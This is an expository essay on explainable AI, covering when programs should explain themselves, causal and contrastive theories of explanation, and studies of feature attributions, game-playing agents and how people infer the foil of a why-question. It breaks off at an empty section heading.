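These findings suggest that a program should explain itself only when the user asks or something unexpected happens. Miller's imagined arthropod program gives its reasons only in answer to a question.

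Constant explanation has drawbacks, and Riveiro lists confusion, extra mental effort and lost time among them. Beretta and Rinzivillo imagine an AI agent that helps someone draft a document and explains its approach, the alternatives and its assumptions at every step, until the user has so much to read that they never finish the document.

To explain an output that surprised a user, a program first has to detect the surprise. Riveiro and Thill concluded that systems need to infer which output a user expected, which is difficult because people rarely state their expectations. *Identifying Explanation Needs* proposes that software should monitor for signs that someone needs an explanation while using it, and respond at that point.

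A more serious weakness is that users may not be surprised when they ought to be. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the photograph. It would label every wolf in a snowy photograph correctly, so a user who saw only those photographs would have no reason to ask how it did so. Likewise, when a model has the same bias as the loan officer using it, the officer will find its decision ordinary.

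Beretta and Rinzivillo connect this problem to several known biases. People who trust an automated system see little point in checking its reasons. After some weeks with an assistant, people may wrongly believe they know how it works and skip its explanations. Someone planning their finances may avoid a note about the advice's limitations because reading it would make them anxious. Beretta and Rinzivillo did not test these illustrations, but the missed instruction in the study by Spillner and colleagues shows how little attention people may pay to an explanation when the AI agrees with them.

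Under Malle and Knobe's conditions, people wonder about an event only if they are aware of it. If a program filters out a job application before any recruiter sees it, the applicant may never learn that a program was involved, and so will not ask it for an explanation.

An explanation may leave users worse off even when they are right to be surprised. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people judged six job applicants from their CVs, using suitability scores from an algorithm. The scores for three applicants were 40% too low. These scores violated participants' expectations more than the accurate ones did, and participants trusted the system less as a result. Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted that explanations would make the errors stand out more, but the explanations did not have this effect. Participants who received them made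 judgments that stayed closer to the wrong scores than those of participants who received none.

The student-dropout study found something similar. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the participant switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% if it was wrong. Among people with no previous experience of AI who read explanations in text, the figures were 77% and 73%, so the text did very little to help them tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

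Having users decide before they see the AI's suggestion, as Spillner and colleagues did, can make useful surprises more likely because users then have their own view to compare with the output. But the longer participants had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it. Overall, when their first answer was wrong and the AI suggested the right one, they kept their own about half the time. For decisions where a mistake would be serious and hard to notice, it would be safer to have someone routinely check the system's reasons, even when the output surprises no one.

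## Explaining by causes rather than by correlations

When a user asks why a program produced an output, its designers need a theory of what would answer the question. Miller thinks everyday explanations should cite causes. He rejects Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive model and Kelley's covariation model because later experiments exposed many problems with both. He and his colleagues had already called the two theories outdated in 2017.

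### Laws and covariation

In 1948, Hempel and Oppenheim thought that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction requires. An astronomer can use Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's present position and velocity to deduce where Mars will be next month. The deduction shows that Mars should be expected there.

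An argument can meet these conditions and still explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives two well-known counterexamples. In the first, one can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this explains the shadow's length. One can just as validly deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. In the second, from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, John Jones is a man who takes birth control pills, and no man who takes them gets pregnant. It follows that Jones won't get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

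An explanation of an AI system can be a valid deduction and still cite an irrelevant factor, a problem Salmon described. Suppose a decision tree first splits customers by whether they are over 40 and then, on both branches, predicts default if the credit score is below 600. A program that prints the path will output "over 40, score below 600, therefore default", which is valid even though the customer's age made no difference to the prediction.

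According to Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory in Psychology*, Kelley proposed in 1967 that people explain behaviour as scientists would, by looking for what varies with it across many observations. Suppose Anna laughs at a comedian. An observer would consider whether other people laugh at him (consensus), whether she laughs at other comedians (distinctiveness) and whether she laughs at him every time (consistency). If everyone laughs at him, and Anna always does but rarely laughs at other comedians, the observer will attribute her laughter to the comedian rather than to her sense of humour.

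But people readily explain things they have seen only once. Michael Scriven, another philosopher, pointed out that someone whose knee hits a desk and tips over an inkwell can explain the spill without comparing it with other spills or stating a law. Hempel replied that anyone who says the knock caused the spill tacitly claims that some law connects such events, though this doesn't help much if nobody can say what the law is.

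Covariation also doesn't establish which variable causes which. If A causes B and B causes C, the three can show the same statistical dependence as if B caused both A and C. Even so, Kelley's model still dominated the textbooks when Malle offered a replacement in *Attributions as Behavior Explanations* (2003).

### What would have happened otherwise

Miller favours an account of causation that goes back to David Hume, who in 1748 defined a cause as something that comes before its effect and without which the effect would not have existed. Lawyers use much the same idea and call it the "but for" test. It gives the right answers about the flagpole and the pills. A shorter pole would have cast a shorter shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on it would not change the pole. Jones would not have become pregnant even without the pills, so the pills were not the cause.

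In 1973 David Lewis developed the idea into a full theory, in which one event causes another if a chain of events connects them and each would not have happened without the one before. The theory has difficulty when something else would have brought about the same result. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) gives the example of two fires advancing on a house. Fire A reaches the house first and burns it down, but fire B would have done so soon afterwards. Most people, and many juries, would blame fire A, even though the house would have burned without it.

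The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the "but for" test but allowed it to be applied in altered circumstances. They describe a situation with a set of variables and an equation for each variable that the model explains. Background conditions, such as whether the wood is dry, have fixed values that together form the context. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, they replace its equation with the new value and recalculate the variables that depend on it. The notation [Y ← y] φ means that φ would be true if someone set Y to y.

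Within a given model and context, X = x is an actual cause of an event φ if it meets three conditions:

1. **Both happened.** X = x and φ are true.
2. **The event depends on the cause, at least in some altered circumstances.** One can divide the variables into a group Z, which contains X and whatever carries its effect, and a group W, which contains the rest. For some other values x′ and w′:
   - (a) [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ. With W set to w′, changing X prevents the event.
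   - (b) [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z\*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and Z′ of Z, where z\* are the values that Z actually had. With X left alone, the event still happens, however many of the other changes one makes.
3. **Nothing is superfluous.** No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions. Otherwise "dropping a match and sneezing" could count as the cause of a fire.

Halpern and Pearl apply this to two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest, where either match is enough to burn it down. A and B are 1 if the first and second arsonists, respectively, drop their matches, and F is 1 if the forest burns. The equation is F = max(A, B), and all three variables are in fact 1. The test of whether the first match is a cause puts A and F in group Z and B in group W.

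| Test of the first match | A | B | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "But for" the first match | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Condition 2(a): remove both matches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Condition 2(b): remove only the second | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest and either match alone would burn it down, the plain "but for" test identifies neither match as a cause, because the forest would have burned even without that match. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, each match is a cause.

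Allowing circumstances to be altered also creates problems. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to poison it. The definition counts the antidote as a cause of the person's survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) therefore allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. Under the modified definition, the antidote alone is not a cause. Neither match alone is a cause either, because with B held at 1 the forest burns whatever the first arsonist does. The two matches together are the cause, and each is part of it.

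Researchers still disagree about how to define actual causation. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, and adds another definition. Halpern concedes that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one. What counts as a cause also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a model of a fire has no variable for oxygen, oxygen cannot be a cause in that model. Halpern and Pearl consider this an advantage, because it shifts the dispute to which model best describes the situation.

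### Do people think this way?

A definition of causation that suits philosophers' examples may have little to do with how people judge causes. In football, a defender who deflects the ball into his own net has scored an own goal only if the ball was not already going in. In *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues (2017) tested whether people compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, even when nobody prompts them to. Participants watched 18 clips in which ball A hits ball B, which then goes through a gate or misses it. One group judged whether A had caused B to go through or had prevented it. Another judged whether B would have gone through if A had not been there. A third judged only how close B had come to the middle of the gate, or how clearly it had missed.

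An eye tracker recorded where participants looked. Before the collision, the group judging causes directed 23% of their eye movements to the path B would have taken without A, even though their instructions had carefully avoided mentioning what might have happened. The figure was 22% in the group that had to imagine A's absence and 6% in the group that judged only the outcome.

The judgements fitted too. Gerstenberg and colleagues predicted how strongly people would agree that A was the cause from how likely it was that the outcome would have been different without A:

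P(A caused the outcome) = P(different outcome | what happened, with A removed)

The probabilities came from the second group's answers, and the predictions correlated at 0.92 with the first group's average ratings. People's judgments of whether A had prevented a goal did not depend on how narrowly B had actually missed.

Each group had only ten people in the final analysis. The eye movements also came before the collision, so they may show people predicting what would happen without A rather than imagining afterwards what would have happened. To address the timing problem, Krasich, O'Neill and De Brigard (2024) had people play a ball-shooting game and then think back on it in front of a blank screen. When participants considered what had caused an outcome, their eyes again moved as if they were imagining alternatives.

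However, people consider more than whether the outcome would have been different. In later work on colliding balls, described in MIT CSAIL's *A Counterfactual Simulation Model of Causal Judgment*, people also gave a ball more credit if it affected how the outcome came about, or would have been sufficient to bring it about. This could explain why people still blame an arsonist whose match was not needed. All of this evidence concerns simple physical events that people can picture, whereas few users could picture what a neural network would have done with a different input.

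### When a probability explains

Under the heading "Probabilities probably don't matter", Miller claimed that a statistic satisfies people poorly as an explanation unless it comes with a cause. He wrote that it still matters whether an explanation is true and likely, although the likeliest explanation is not always the best one for a particular person.

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because 30% of borrowers in her town default. She is likely to ask why they default and what that has to do with her. If the bank adds that the town's main employer has closed, the figure makes sense, and she can point out that she works somewhere else. The probability is still useful because it shows how serious the problem is, but she could not do anything with it until she knew the cause.

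The eye-tracking results are consistent with this claim but do not test it, because nobody in those experiments chose between a causal explanation and a statistical one.

### Causes of an output and causes in the world

LIME changes a model's inputs and records what the model does, which is an experiment on the model. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, therefore classed it as causal attribution, although its feature attributions may look like the kind of statistical answer he warned against. But feature attributions can still fail to show how causes work together. In an invented example, one bank refuses a loan if the applicant has a low income or has missed payments, and another refuses only if both are true. Both banks refuse an applicant with both problems. If a refusal counts as 1 and the base value is the score of 0 for someone with neither problem, SHAP gives each feature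 ½ at both banks.

| | Bank that refuses for either problem | Bank that refuses only for both |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of each feature | ½ | ½ |
| Halpern and Pearl's definition | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern's 2015 definition | The two together are the cause | Each is a cause |
| What the applicant must change | Both | Either one |

Only Halpern's revised definition separates the two banks in the way that matters to the applicant.

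Even a complete account of what caused an output may not explain what causes the thing the output predicts. For example, a program could estimate a flagpole's height from its shadow. The shadow would be a cause of the estimate but not of the height.

This matters more when people might act on the explanation. Suppose a hospital's program has no data on whether patients smoke, and estimates their risk of lung cancer as 10% if their fingers are stained with tobacco and 1% if they aren't. If one patient in five has stains, the average estimate is 2.8%. For a patient with stained fingers, SHAP attributes 7.2 percentage points of the estimate to the stains. This correctly describes the program, whose estimate would fall to 1% if the stains were gone. But smoking causes both the stains and the cancer, so removing the stains would not lower the patient's risk.

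This explanation is correct for an auditor who wants to know what the program relies on. The patient probably wanted to know what causes his risk, and a chart titled "reasons for your risk" would make him more likely to think he had been told. Better analysis of the program would not help him, because the program has learned only that stains and cancer go together. Someone has to supply the causal knowledge from outside the program.

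### Explaining a game-playing agent

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) used a causal graph to explain the behaviour of programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. Their main example was an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables, such as the number of barracks the agent has. They drew the graph by hand. Each arrow stands for the effect of one variable on another when the agent takes a certain action. They estimated the sizes of these effects by fitting an equation for each variable and action to the agent's recorded experience.

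To answer "why did you do that?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards it could lead to. The full chain might overwhelm the user, so the program keeps only the first and last links, which give the action's immediate effect and its goal. To answer "why didn't you do something else?", it also calculates the conditions under which the other action would have been better, and includes only what differs.

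In one example, the agent builds a supply depot and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has one depot, and the program calculates that barracks would be the better choice if it had three. The program therefore answers that the agent built the depot to increase its number of depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

Madumal and colleagues first checked whether their equations could predict the agent's next action. The best-performing type of equation did so 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II. In five simpler test environments, the best accuracy ranged from 57% to 86% and was lowest for a walking robot, whose continuous movements the method handles poorly.

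They then recruited 120 people online and split them into four equal groups. Participants watched five short clips of the agent playing, and all but one group could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. Afterwards they watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
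|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| A variable that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal chain, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Causal chain | 10.90 |

The means hardly change when "I don't know" earns no points, so participants rarely chose it. This is true even though the first two groups scored close to the 8 points that choosing it every time would have earned, which makes them look as if they had learned almost nothing. With no points for "I don't know", participants who saw the simpler causal chains predicted about five and a half of the eight actions correctly, compared with a little over four for those who saw no explanation. The simpler chains did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the likely effects (p = 0.034), but the detailed version did not do significantly better than either.

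Participants also rated the simpler chains as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the likely effects, but did not report significantly better understanding. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that it was not a trustworthy player.

The study is good evidence that these explanations help people predict what an agent will do, but weaker evidence that causal explanations work better than correlational ones. When people were told which variable an action was likely to increase, they too learned about an effect of the action. They were not told how that effect led to the agent's goal, and the goal may have made the difference.

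The graph also describes how the game works, not how the agent's network chooses its moves. To explain those moves from the graph, the method assumes that the agent pursues its rewards sensibly. If a quirk of training made the agent build depots for no good reason, the program would still explain that the agent built them in order to destroy the enemy. The 94.7% figure suggests that this would seldom matter in StarCraft II, but it would matter more often for the walking robot.

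### Searching for the causes

Drawing a graph by hand is feasible for nine variables. Designers who only need to know what caused a program's output can sometimes skip the graph and run the program with different inputs to see what would have happened. This is difficult because there are so many possible causes. A program with 30 yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion sets of inputs that might together be the cause.

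Engineers have nevertheless put the definition to use. *Causal Repair of Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems* (2023) applies it to physical machinery partly controlled by learned software, and describes earlier work that used a logic solver to find the causes of faults in such systems. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) proposed algorithms that find actual causes approximately, with a precision that the user can adjust. An approximate search may miss a cause or include something irrelevant. An engineer looking for a fault can check the result by running the system again, but a loan applicant usually can't and would have to trust it.

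## Why one outcome rather than another

Even a program that reliably found the causes of an outcome would find more of them than a user wants to hear. Which ones answer the user's question depends on the foil, the alternative the user is comparing the outcome with. Suppose someone asks why Fred opened the window. "Because he was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the window shut. It fails if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot was an equally good reason to do that, but "Because he wanted fresh air" would work. The foil affects which answer is good even though Fred's action and its causes are the same in both cases.

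### The alternatives behind a why-question

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, held that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation must first work out what such a question asks. In his account three things determine it:

- the topic, which is the fact the person asks about;
- the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic;
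- the relevance relation, which settles what kind of reason the person wants, such as the events leading up to the fact, a motive or a function.

A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of the class, because A". It commits the speaker to four claims: P is true, the other alternatives in the class are false, A is true, and A is the kind of reason the questioner is asking for. Some questions therefore rest on a false assumption. If an applicant asks why the bank refused her and not her brother, but it refused him too, a program should correct her instead of explaining.

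In van Fraassen's example, Eve's offer explains why Adam ate an apple rather than a pear, while his motives explain why he ate it rather than refusing. Gijsbers notes in *Explanation and determination* (2011) that "because he was hungry" explains only some of these contrasts.

A good answer also has to favour the topic over its alternatives, which is different from making the topic likely. Suppose ten of a thousand possible outcomes have a 9.9% chance each and the other 990 share the remaining 1%. New information leaves one of the ten at 9% and spreads the other 91% evenly over everything else. That outcome is now slightly less likely than before, but about a hundred times as likely as any rival. (These figures adapt van Fraassen's example, because his own don't add up to 100%.)

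Denis Hilton reached much the same view from social psychology. He held that people explain why an event happened in one case rather than in a contrasting one. Experiments by the psychologists Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon give this some support. When they asked people to explain why an item belonged to a category, people implicitly contrasted that category with another, and the contrast affected what they learned.

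### Citing a difference

Van Fraassen let context determine which reasons are relevant. David Lewis gave a more definite rule in *Causal Explanation*, which is that explaining why P happened rather than Q means citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. His example was why he visited Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford. An invitation from Monash explains the choice, but his wish to see friends does not, because he had friends in both places.

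The philosopher Peter Lipton found a flaw in Lewis's test in *Making a Difference*. (He is not the Lipton who criticized papers on interpretability.) Suppose both universities had invited Lewis. Monash's invitation would still pass the test, because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash rather than Oxford.

Lipton's difference condition requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. If only Monash invited Lewis, its invitation has no counterpart and explains why he chose Monash over Oxford. Monash's invitation no longer explains the choice if Oxford invited him too. The condition also rules out heat as the explanation in Fred's case, because he was just as hot while the air conditioning stayed off.

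The two outcomes don't have to exclude each other. One of Lipton's examples is a famine in India. A drought explains why there was a famine this year rather than in other years. It does not explain why India had a famine when other countries with a drought did not. The government's failure to store food might explain that.

Lipton thought contrastive questions are often easier to answer than plain ones, an advantage he called "sufficiency on the cheap". To give conditions that guaranteed the famine, an explainer would have to cover the weather, farming, trade, politics and much else. To explain why the famine happened this year rather than last year, the explainer needs to know only what differed between the two years, and can leave out every cause they share, including those that neither the explainer nor the questioner has heard of.

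Asking why one outcome occurred rather than another may also produce a more useful answer. If a car is emitting black smoke, a complete list of causes will include many that the engine needs to run, and removing one of those would only stop the car. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally directs attention to the fault.

But explaining a contrast can also require more than a plain explanation provides. A physicist can explain why the mercury in a thermometer rose by assuming that the glass held, but this does not explain why the mercury rose rather than breaking the glass. Two cases rarely differ in only one way, and Lipton had no rule for choosing among several differences. He also could not define exactly which events correspond. For example, Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that does not explain why he preferred Monash to Oxford.

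### Miller's two kinds of contrastive question

In his 2018 paper *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller expressed the difference condition in terms of Halpern and Pearl's equations. He distinguished two kinds of question. The first is about one situation, where the fact and the foil exclude each other, as in "Why did the program label image J a spider rather than a beetle?" The second compares two situations that both occurred, as in "Why did it label J a spider but K a beetle?" Miller calls the label for K a surrogate rather than strictly a foil, because it really happened.

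The answer to either question is a pair of values for the same variables, X = x and X = y. Leaving out some technicalities, the pair has to meet these conditions:

| | "Why P rather than Q?" | "Why P here but Q there?" |
|---|---|---|
| First value | X = x is part of an actual cause of P | X = x is part of an actual cause of P in the first situation |
| Second value | Q is false, but in some altered version of the situation X = y would be part of an actual cause of Q | X = y is part of an actual cause of Q in the second situation |
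| Difference | Every variable in X differs between x and y | The same |
| Completeness | X includes every variable that qualifies | The same |

Suppose Miller's arthropod program chooses the type that matches an image on the most features, and image J has all five features of a spider. The complete answer to why J is classified as a spider rather than a beetle lists four differences: J has eight legs rather than six, eight eyes rather than two, simple eyes rather than compound ones, and no wings rather than two. The answer omits the stinger because neither a spider nor a beetle has one.

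Now suppose K is a beetle with its wings folded out of sight, so that the program counts none. K still matches the description of a beetle better than any other. The answer to the second question now has only three pairs, because the program counted the same number of wings on J and K. To answer the first question, the program had to work out what J would have been like as a beetle, whereas it could answer the second by comparing two records.

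Miller, again following Halpern and Pearl, required that an explanation add to what the explainee already knows, so a complete set of differences is not enough to explain an outcome to a particular person. Several differences can still meet this definition, which gives no reason to prefer one, the same problem Lipton had left open.

### Subtracting one attribution from another

A small change can make a feature attribution contrastive. Suppose a different arthropod classifier gives each type a score and chooses the type with the highest. These invented figures show what three features contribute to two of the scores:

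| Feature | Spider | Beetle | Spider minus beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairiness | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Legs | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| Eyes | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 4 |

A plain attribution for "spider" puts hairiness first. Someone who wants to know why the animal isn't a beetle would learn very little from that, because hairiness counted just as much towards "beetle". In the last column, the legs come first and hairiness drops out. The order could change again with another foil. If the classifier also had a "scorpion" class, which it associated with eight legs and no hair, an explanation of why the animal isn't a scorpion would leave out the legs and put hairiness first.

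Subtracting one class's SHAP values from the other's gives exactly the same numbers as applying SHAP directly to the difference between the two scores. But the user can't tell from the legs' +3 alone that it combines two points for "spider" with one against "beetle".

Even plain attributions can have an unstated foil. SHAP compares a prediction with the model's average output, whether or not the user had that comparison in mind. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) warn in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* that people read a comparison into an explanation, and that it may not be the comparison the method made.

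Their own method works inside the network. The last layer of a typical classifier turns an input into a list of numbers, h, and gives each class a score by multiplying these numbers by that class's weights, w, and adding up the results. Subtracting the foil's weights from the fact's gives a single direction:

u = w(fact) − w(foil)

The model favours the fact over the foil exactly when u · h is above zero. The part of h at right angles to u adds equally to both scores, as hairiness did, so Jacovi and colleagues keep only the part that lies along u. They then remove part of the input, or part of the model's internal representation of it, and measure how much this changes the probability of the fact relative to the foil.

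They applied this to a model that reads short biographies and assigns each person one of 27 professions. Removing information about gender affected the choice of "paralegal" over "attorney" far more than the choice between any other pair, with an effect of 0.80 on a scale that goes up to 1. The next largest effect was 0.23, for "professor" over "teacher". In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men. A plain attribution could have shown an auditor that gender influenced the label "paralegal", but not that it mattered mainly for telling paralegals from attorneys. The removal technique detects only information that the last layer can use in a weighted sum, so finding no effect would not prove that a model ignored gender.

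Contrast matters even more when explaining language models, since they choose each word from tens of thousands. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", and it continued with "barking". Plain attributions usually give the most weight to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That explains why the next word ends in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" end that way too. When Yin and Neubig tested why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", their method highlighted "dog", and when they replaced "crying" with "walking", it highlighted "stop".

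They adapted three existing methods. In the simplest, they erase one input word and see how much further the score of the predicted word falls than the score of the foil:

contribution of a word = (fall in the target's score) − (fall in the foil's score)

Their first test used sentences in which grammar determines the correct word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Overall, the contrastive methods identified these deciding words better than the non-contrastive methods, which sometimes did no better than random numbers.

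In the second test, ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had given the higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation.

| Method | Correct, plain | Correct, contrastive | Rated useful, plain | Rated useful, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 65.6% | 62.1% | 63.9% |
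| Erasure | 63.1% | 64.6% | 46.5% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that the gains in accuracy are statistically significant once they allow for differences between participants and between pairs of words. But with 800 answers in each condition, the gains come to 13 and 12 extra correct answers, and in a simple comparison gaps of that size could easily be due to chance. The test's design also favoured contrastive explanations, because it offered participants the same two words that the explanations compared. Participants rated contrastive erasure much more useful than plain erasure, even though it barely improved their guesses. The evidence from the grammar test that contrast picks out the right words is stronger than the evidence from this second test that it helps people, and the participants in the second test were machine-learning students.

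Researchers have added contrast to other kinds of explanation. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) extends Grad-CAM, a method that produces saliency maps, so that the maps can be used to answer "why P, rather than Q?". Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, deals with programs that plan sequences of actions for machines such as robots. A user might ask why the plan includes one action rather than another. Sarwar's program adds the user's alternative to the planning problem as a requirement, makes a new plan and shows how it differs from the original, for instance by taking longer. If no plan can meet the requirement, the program tries to prove this, and a proof also answers the user's question.

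### Questions about plain facts

The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber objected in 2002 to the claim that all requests for explanation are contrastive. Some people want to know how a plain fact came about, without comparing it to anything, and a good answer gives them an unbroken chain of causes leading up to it. In *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, Weber and Van Bouwel (2009) point out that others also recognise more than one kind of explanation. Lewis himself distinguished plain why-questions from contrastive ones.

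Gijsbers (2018) frames the dispute as whether an explanation explains a single thing or a contrast between that thing and its alternatives. A defender of contrast can say that "why P?" is short for "why P rather than not-P?". Lipton found such questions hopelessly vague, because a thing can fail to happen in countless ways, each with a different history. The reply therefore gives every question a foil, but one too vague to be useful. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubted that causal explanations are always contrastive and thought older theories could deal with them even if they were.

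Van Bouwel and Weber's objection matters most for auditors and investigators. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, an investigator will want to know every step from the camera to the brakes, because someone might be responsible for any of them. Or suppose a program reads chest X-rays, and a label printed by one hospital's scanner raises its scores for pneumonia and tuberculosis equally. If a doctor asks why the program chose pneumonia rather than tuberculosis, the answer will leave out the label, because subtracting what the two diagnoses share also removes the mistakes they share.

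The objection is weaker for lay users. Madumal and colleagues' explanations helped people predict what the game-playing agent would do, even though they left out the middle of the causal chain. A plain feature attribution doesn't give the investigator an unbroken chain either, since it connects the input to the output and skips the steps in between.

### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

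A contrastive explanation cites what made the difference between the fact and the foil. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The two are easy to confuse because a cause that made a difference sounds like something whose absence would have changed the result.

A contrastive answer can be true even when the corresponding counterfactual is false. When the arthropod program that counts matching features labels an animal a spider, "It has eight legs, and beetles have six" is a true contrastive answer, but "If it had had six legs, the program would have labelled it a beetle" is false, because the animal would still have matched a spider on four features and a beetle on only two. A true counterfactual has to change at least three features, for example by giving the animal six legs and two compound eyes.

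A counterfactual explanation doesn't need a particular foil, because a change that produces any other output may be enough. When there are only two possible outputs, such as granting or refusing a loan, this makes no difference, because the other output is the only possible foil.

Research communities use these terms differently. What Riveiro and Thill called counterfactual explanations, for instance, are contrastive in the sense used here. Conversely, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a "contrastive reason" as a set of features that can change the prediction if their values change. Their definition names no foil, and they acknowledge that it is close to a counterfactual explanation. They also cite Yin and Neubig as evidence that such reasons help people predict a model's behavior better than feature attributions do, but Yin and Neubig compared only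 two kinds of feature attribution, so their results do not show this.

Bassan and colleagues also summarise results on how hard such reasons are to compute. These results bear on Lipton's claim that differences are easier to give than full explanations. They compare contrastive reasons with sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. For a decision tree, a computer can find the smallest contrastive reason efficiently, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is efficient in every case. For a neural network, even finding the smallest contrastive reason is NP-hard, and finding the smallest sufficient reason is thought to be harder.

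## Working out which alternative the questioner has in mind

According to a well-known story, someone asked the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he answered, "because that's where the money is". That explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly. Sutton's reply was true and cited a real difference between the fact and a foil, but it used a different foil from the one the questioner had in mind.

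A program that gives contrastive explanations can easily make the same mistake, because people seldom state the foil. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people animations of three plans, such as one for getting a family across a river, and collected 168 questions about them. Participants named another action they had expected in only 35 of the questions. For example, one asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman, and added that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. In another 92, participants asked why the plan included or left out an action, without naming a replacement.

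Krarup and colleagues treat those 92 as questions about why P happened rather than not-P. A planning program can answer such a question by making a new plan without the action, much as Sarwar's program makes one with a user's alternative. But the planner then chooses the alternative, which may not be the one the user had in mind.

Except in planning, not-P is usually too vague to serve as a foil. Miller also cites Lipton's argument that explaining why P happened rather than not-P means giving all of P's causes.

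According to Miller, people are good at inferring the foil from a speaker's words and tone. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door and stresses "Elizabeth", they probably expected somebody else to open it. If they stress "door", they may have expected her to open the window. A typed question doesn't show which word the person would stress.

### How people guess the foil

Listeners might also work out the foil from the situation. Since people tend to ask why when something surprises them, the foil could be whatever seemed likely beforehand. Or it could be the alternative most similar to what happened, an idea Miller drew from Lipton's view that a sensible fact and foil have largely similar histories. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) tested both possibilities and a third, that once listeners know the outcome, they consider what could have happened instead.

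The study used 15 vignettes, made up of five short scenarios in three versions each. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. Two hundred adults in the United States, split into four groups, read all 15 vignettes and chose one of three options for each. Each group answered a different question.

| Group | People | Question | Correlation with choice of foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil | 51 | What did the questioner mean? | n/a |
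| Prior expectation | 49 | What do you think could happen next? | 0.58 |
| Closeness | 48 | What do you think is closest to what happened? | 0.62 |
| Hindsight | 52 | What do you think could have happened instead? | 0.82 |

Across all 45 options, the correlations compare how often each group chose an option with how often the first group chose it as the foil. Hindsight alone accounted for 67% of the variation in foil choices, compared with 33% for prior expectation and 37% for closeness. Besch and Gerstenberg also used each group's answers to predict individual people's foil choices. Compared with treating the three options as equally likely, hindsight predicted these choices far better, closeness somewhat better, and prior expectation worse.

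One version of the window scenario suggests why. Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would cool the room better than an open window. Before anything happens, a reader might expect Frank to do something or someone to turn on the air conditioning. After learning that Sally opened the window, the reader can infer that she is hot too or wants to do Frank a favour. Either motive would explain why she acted, but not why she chose the window, so the most likely foil is that she would turn on the air conditioning.

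Listeners seem to infer the foil by working backwards from the outcome, which rules out some alternatives that seemed likely before. The foil may therefore differ from the outcome the questioner first expected. A program that only forecast what users expect before they see an output would often choose a different foil from a human listener.

The experiment may exaggerate the advantage of hindsight. Asking what could have happened instead is very close to asking for the foil, so the two groups may have agreed partly because they were answering nearly the same question. Knowing the outcome can't be the whole reason they agreed, since the closeness group knew it too. More fundamentally, nobody had really asked the questions, so the study could measure whether people agree about what a questioner meant, but not whether they are right. A whole group could have misunderstood in the way Sutton did.

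### How language models guess it

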